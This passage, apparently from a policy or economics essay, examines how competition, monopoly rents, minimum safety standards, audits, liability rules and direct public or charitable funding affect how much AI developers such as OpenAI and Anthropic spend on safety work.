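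The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has made larger but vaguer promises. It committed $25 billion in October 2025 without saying when it would spend the money, and in March 2026 it promised $1 billion over the following year, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The money also covers health research and the effects of AI on jobs, so safety will get only part of it. In 2024 the foundation gave away $7.6 million. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) identifies about $2 million of that as going to AI safety.

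The foundation's wealth is mainly its 26% stake in OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion when the foundation made these pledges. A serious threat of entry would reduce the value of that stake, so the foundation would be less able to pay for safety work outside the company.

### Rents that never reach safety

A dominant developer would fund more safety work only if it wanted to. In the illustration, an unthreatened monopolist that gave 2% of its profit to safety would spend only 22.5, while a developer that gave 20% would spend 100 from less than half the profit. Taking away a careless monopolist's rents would therefore reduce safety work very little.

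Growth has not obviously led Anthropic to devote a larger share of its effort to safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a forum post, finds that safety's share of the company's published research has fallen. The post acknowledges that product teams may have begun to publish more, so the decline isn't strong evidence of a change in priorities.

Safety spending may depend as much on who controls a developer's money as on how much it has. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* describes a special share that gives Anthropic's seven founders 50.1% of the votes on important matters. The founders could accept lower profits for safety even if other shareholders objected. But thezvi thinks the company plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

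### Rules that could protect safety work

A minimum standard that also applies to entrants, like the European Union's AI Act, keeps them from saving money or time by skipping safety work. Constantin reports that OpenAI says its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to computing overhead. An entrant could avoid that expense if the law did not require monitoring.

Tsoy finds that minimum standards for the developer or its clients never reduce total safety investment as long as everyone stays in the market. Very strict standards can make clients give up AI or drive the developer out. Tsoy analyzes entry separately, but combining the two analyses suggests that a standard could help the incumbent. In the example with ten clients and an equally good entrant, if the law raised the cost of the required safety work from 30 to 60, the incumbent's profit would rise from 120 to 240, because the entrant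 would have to recover the whole 60 from one client. This holds as long as the entrant's offer is still better for clients than having no AI.

Audits could check that companies meet a standard. Tsoy assumes they work perfectly, which is far from today's practice. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations that will examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from inside the company. This scrutiny is voluntary, so a new competitor need not accept it.

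Liability is a less dependable way to increase safety spending. Tsoy finds that moving existing liability from clients to the developer changes only the fee, because the developer passes the cost back to clients. Additional liability increases safety investment if the accidents are preventable, but if most aren't, it makes AI less profitable and may reduce that investment.

Liability also has less effect on a company that could not pay. Suppose a $20 million precaution would remove a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. A developer worth $100 billion would expect to lose $100 million without the precaution, so it would buy it. A newcomer worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $10 million and it would save money by taking the risk. If new entrants competed away most of the incumbent's value, the incumbent's incentive would weaken in the same way. Compulsory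 insurance could help, but no insurer could cover the worst catastrophes.

None of these rules would do much for open-ended research, because a regulator can't easily specify what a company should discover. Governments and charities can fund it directly. The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, had over £27 million in February 2026, including $7.5 million from OpenAI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The fund doesn't depend on any one developer's rents, but it is tiny by the industry's standards. OpenAI's contribution was about 0.04% of the $19 billion it had spent on research and development the year before.
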